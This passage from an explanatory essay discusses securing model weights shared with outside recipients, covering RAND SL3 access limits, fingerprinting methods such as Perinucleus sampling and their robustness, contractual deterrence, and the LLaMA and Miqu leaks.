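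A large bank may already meet many of the requirements of RAND's SL3, since it has to protect its payment systems from organised criminals and its own staff. The limits on how many people have access are harder to meet. SL3 would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. If those limits apply to the model as a whole, 12 recipients with five such people each would already exceed the 50-person limit. SL3 would also bar third-party services from having access to the weights, which is hard to meet if a readable copy goes to a company that outsources its computing.

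Small recipients would struggle more to meet SL3, which requires continual penetration testing, an elite outside team that tests the defences, and security staff who have dealt with persistent attackers. An AI developer can spread those costs over its whole business, while a hospital or a water company would have to bear them for one model. An encrypted copy reduces what the recipient has to protect, but it still depends on good physical security.

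A developer could therefore require recipients to meet the level it sets for itself and have someone independent check this before delivery. This would probably limit access to a few large organisations, which would also keep *n* small in the calculation above. It would often exclude the organisations that most need help.

### Putting a fingerprint in each copy

LLaMA's identifier was reportedly in the files, where anyone who noticed it could delete it. A fingerprint in the weights is harder to find. It identifies the model itself, whereas "watermark" usually means a statistical pattern in text that shows which model wrote it.

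*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Perinucleus sampling. The developer writes secret questions, chooses an unusual but sensible answer to each, and fine-tunes the recipient's copy until it gives those answers. To check a suspicious model later, the developer asks it the same questions and counts how many of its answers match.

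Suppose a secret question asks what to plant in a shady corner. The model's most likely first words are "ferns" (55 per cent) and "hostas" (30 per cent), followed by "ivy", "moss" and "mint". The developer rules out the most likely words until their combined probability reaches at least 80 per cent, which here removes the first two. It then picks one of the next three at random, in this case "moss", and trains the bank's copy to start its answer with that word. This changes the model less than teaching it a nonsensical answer would, so it does less harm to the model's other abilities.

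An innocent model might say "moss" by chance, so the developer needs many questions. Nasery and colleagues prove a limit on the risk of a false match:

chance of a false match ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

Here *M* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of matches the developer requires, and *k* is the number of words it picked from. With 100 questions, three words and a threshold of 60 matches, the chance is at most about one in 1.5 million.

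Earlier methods could add a few hundred fingerprints at most before the model got noticeably worse. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 to Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance. A large supply matters because using a fingerprint's question to prove ownership can reveal the question, and anyone running a stolen copy can then block it. The researchers assume that each question may work only once.

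### Recipients who compare copies

If every recipient had entirely different fingerprints, three banks could find them by comparing their copies' answers. If one copy answered "moss" and the other two answered "ferns", the difference would reveal a fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that any three copies share some. All three copies give the same odd answer to those questions, so the banks have no reason to suspect anything.

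In their test, the developer made 2,048 copies and put each fingerprint in each copy with a probability of 0.243. With a little over 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy, they could almost always identify one of three colluding recipients. This works because a model built from three copies gives the odd answers for all the fingerprints those copies share, about 29 on average (2,048 × 0.243³), while an innocent recipient's copy contains only about seven of those 29.

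The method identifies at least one member of a colluding group, but not necessarily all of them. The number of fingerprints that guarantees this grows slowly with the number of recipients but quickly with the group's size *K*, in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹. Going from three colluders to four multiplies it by about 25. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running several copies for every request is expensive. That expense would not discourage a government, and recipients who first merged their copies into one would avoid it.

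A thief who breaks into a supplier shared by several recipients gains the advantages of collusion without any of them consenting. The fingerprints would then point to banks whose only part in the leak was choosing the same supplier.

### What survives fine-tuning and merging

A recipient who fine-tunes a model might erase some of its fingerprints without trying to. When Nasery and colleagues put 8,192 fingerprints into a model and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, over 60 per cent survived, which is still far more than the developer needs for a confident match. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77 per cent survived. A less cautious way of inserting them raised survival to 97 per cent, but the model's score on a set of standard tests fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

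Other designers report similar results for fine-tuning, with exceptions. *CTCC* (2025) spreads each secret question over several turns of a conversation. Its fingerprints mostly survived fine-tuning, but only about 41 per cent did in one combination of model and training data.

Merging, which blends the weights of two models, is a harder test because it dilutes the fingerprinted model. *FPEdit* (2025) found that generally fewer fingerprints survived as the unmarked model's share increased. *KinGuard* (2026) fingerprints a model by training it on a body of knowledge instead of isolated questions and answers. Nearly all of its fingerprints survived merging with a mathematics model, while those from two older methods were quickly lost.

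The designers ran all of these tests themselves, and none involved a thief trying to avoid detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) played the part of someone who runs a stolen copy as a hosted service and wants to hide its origin. They evaded the check every time for eight of ten published methods, and the model remained useful to customers. The eight include Perinucleus sampling, which Nasery had helped to develop, and *FPEdit*. *KinGuard* and *CTCC* were not among the ten.

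This is strong evidence against relying on secret questions to catch a determined thief. It is weaker evidence about leaks like Meta's and Mistral's, where the weights became public, because a developer can then examine the file directly. Nasery, Contente and colleagues did not test that. They also cite a case in which questioning a model worked. In 2024 outsiders used it to investigate Llama3-V, whose makers had built it from another team's model without proper credit, and the model was eventually withdrawn.

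A fingerprint can't help trace a leaked copy that the developer never finds. An intelligence service that stole the bank's copy would have every reason to run it privately, where the developer could not query or examine it.

### What tracing and contracts can deter

A successful trace shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. The culprit could be a bank employee, a burglar or a supplier. It could also be someone at the developer, which made the bank's copy and knows its fingerprints. The contract should therefore specify who pays if a recipient's copy appears in public. An independent party should also keep a sealed record of the fingerprints, because otherwise the bank could reasonably dispute the evidence.

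After the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University built a variant called Alpaca but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms, but bad actors could use the leaked files anyway. Contract penalties also fall mainly on the organisation, even though the decision to leak may be made by one employee. Mensch's description of the Miqu leaker doesn't suggest that the person considered the damages beforehand.

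Deterrence can still be useful before a leak. If the prospect of being traced halves each recipient's yearly risk of leaking the model from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak in a year among 100 recipients falls from 63 to 39 per cent. Admitting only 50 recipients would reduce the chance by about the same amount. After a leak, damages compensate the developer for lost sales but do not help people whom criminals attack with the model.

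### Whether an old or weak model matters

Mensch played down the leak partly by calling the model old. This is sometimes a fair reply, because a leak does little harm to a developer that is about to publish something better. In July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2. *Runaway LLaMA* argues that earlier open models had done far more good than harm and that wide access to LLaMA would help research.

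However, Miqu is a poor example of a harmless old model. Mistral had built it from Llama 2 and finished the main training in September 2023, only four months before the leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early tests by users, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks and beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. An old version can also help people undo the disguise on a newer partial copy.

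When a developer restricts a model because it is good at hacking, the timing of a leak matters most. Once open models have nearly caught up, a leak gives attackers little that they would not soon have anyway. LLaMA leaked about a week after its release, and a leak that early would take away nearly all of defenders' head start.
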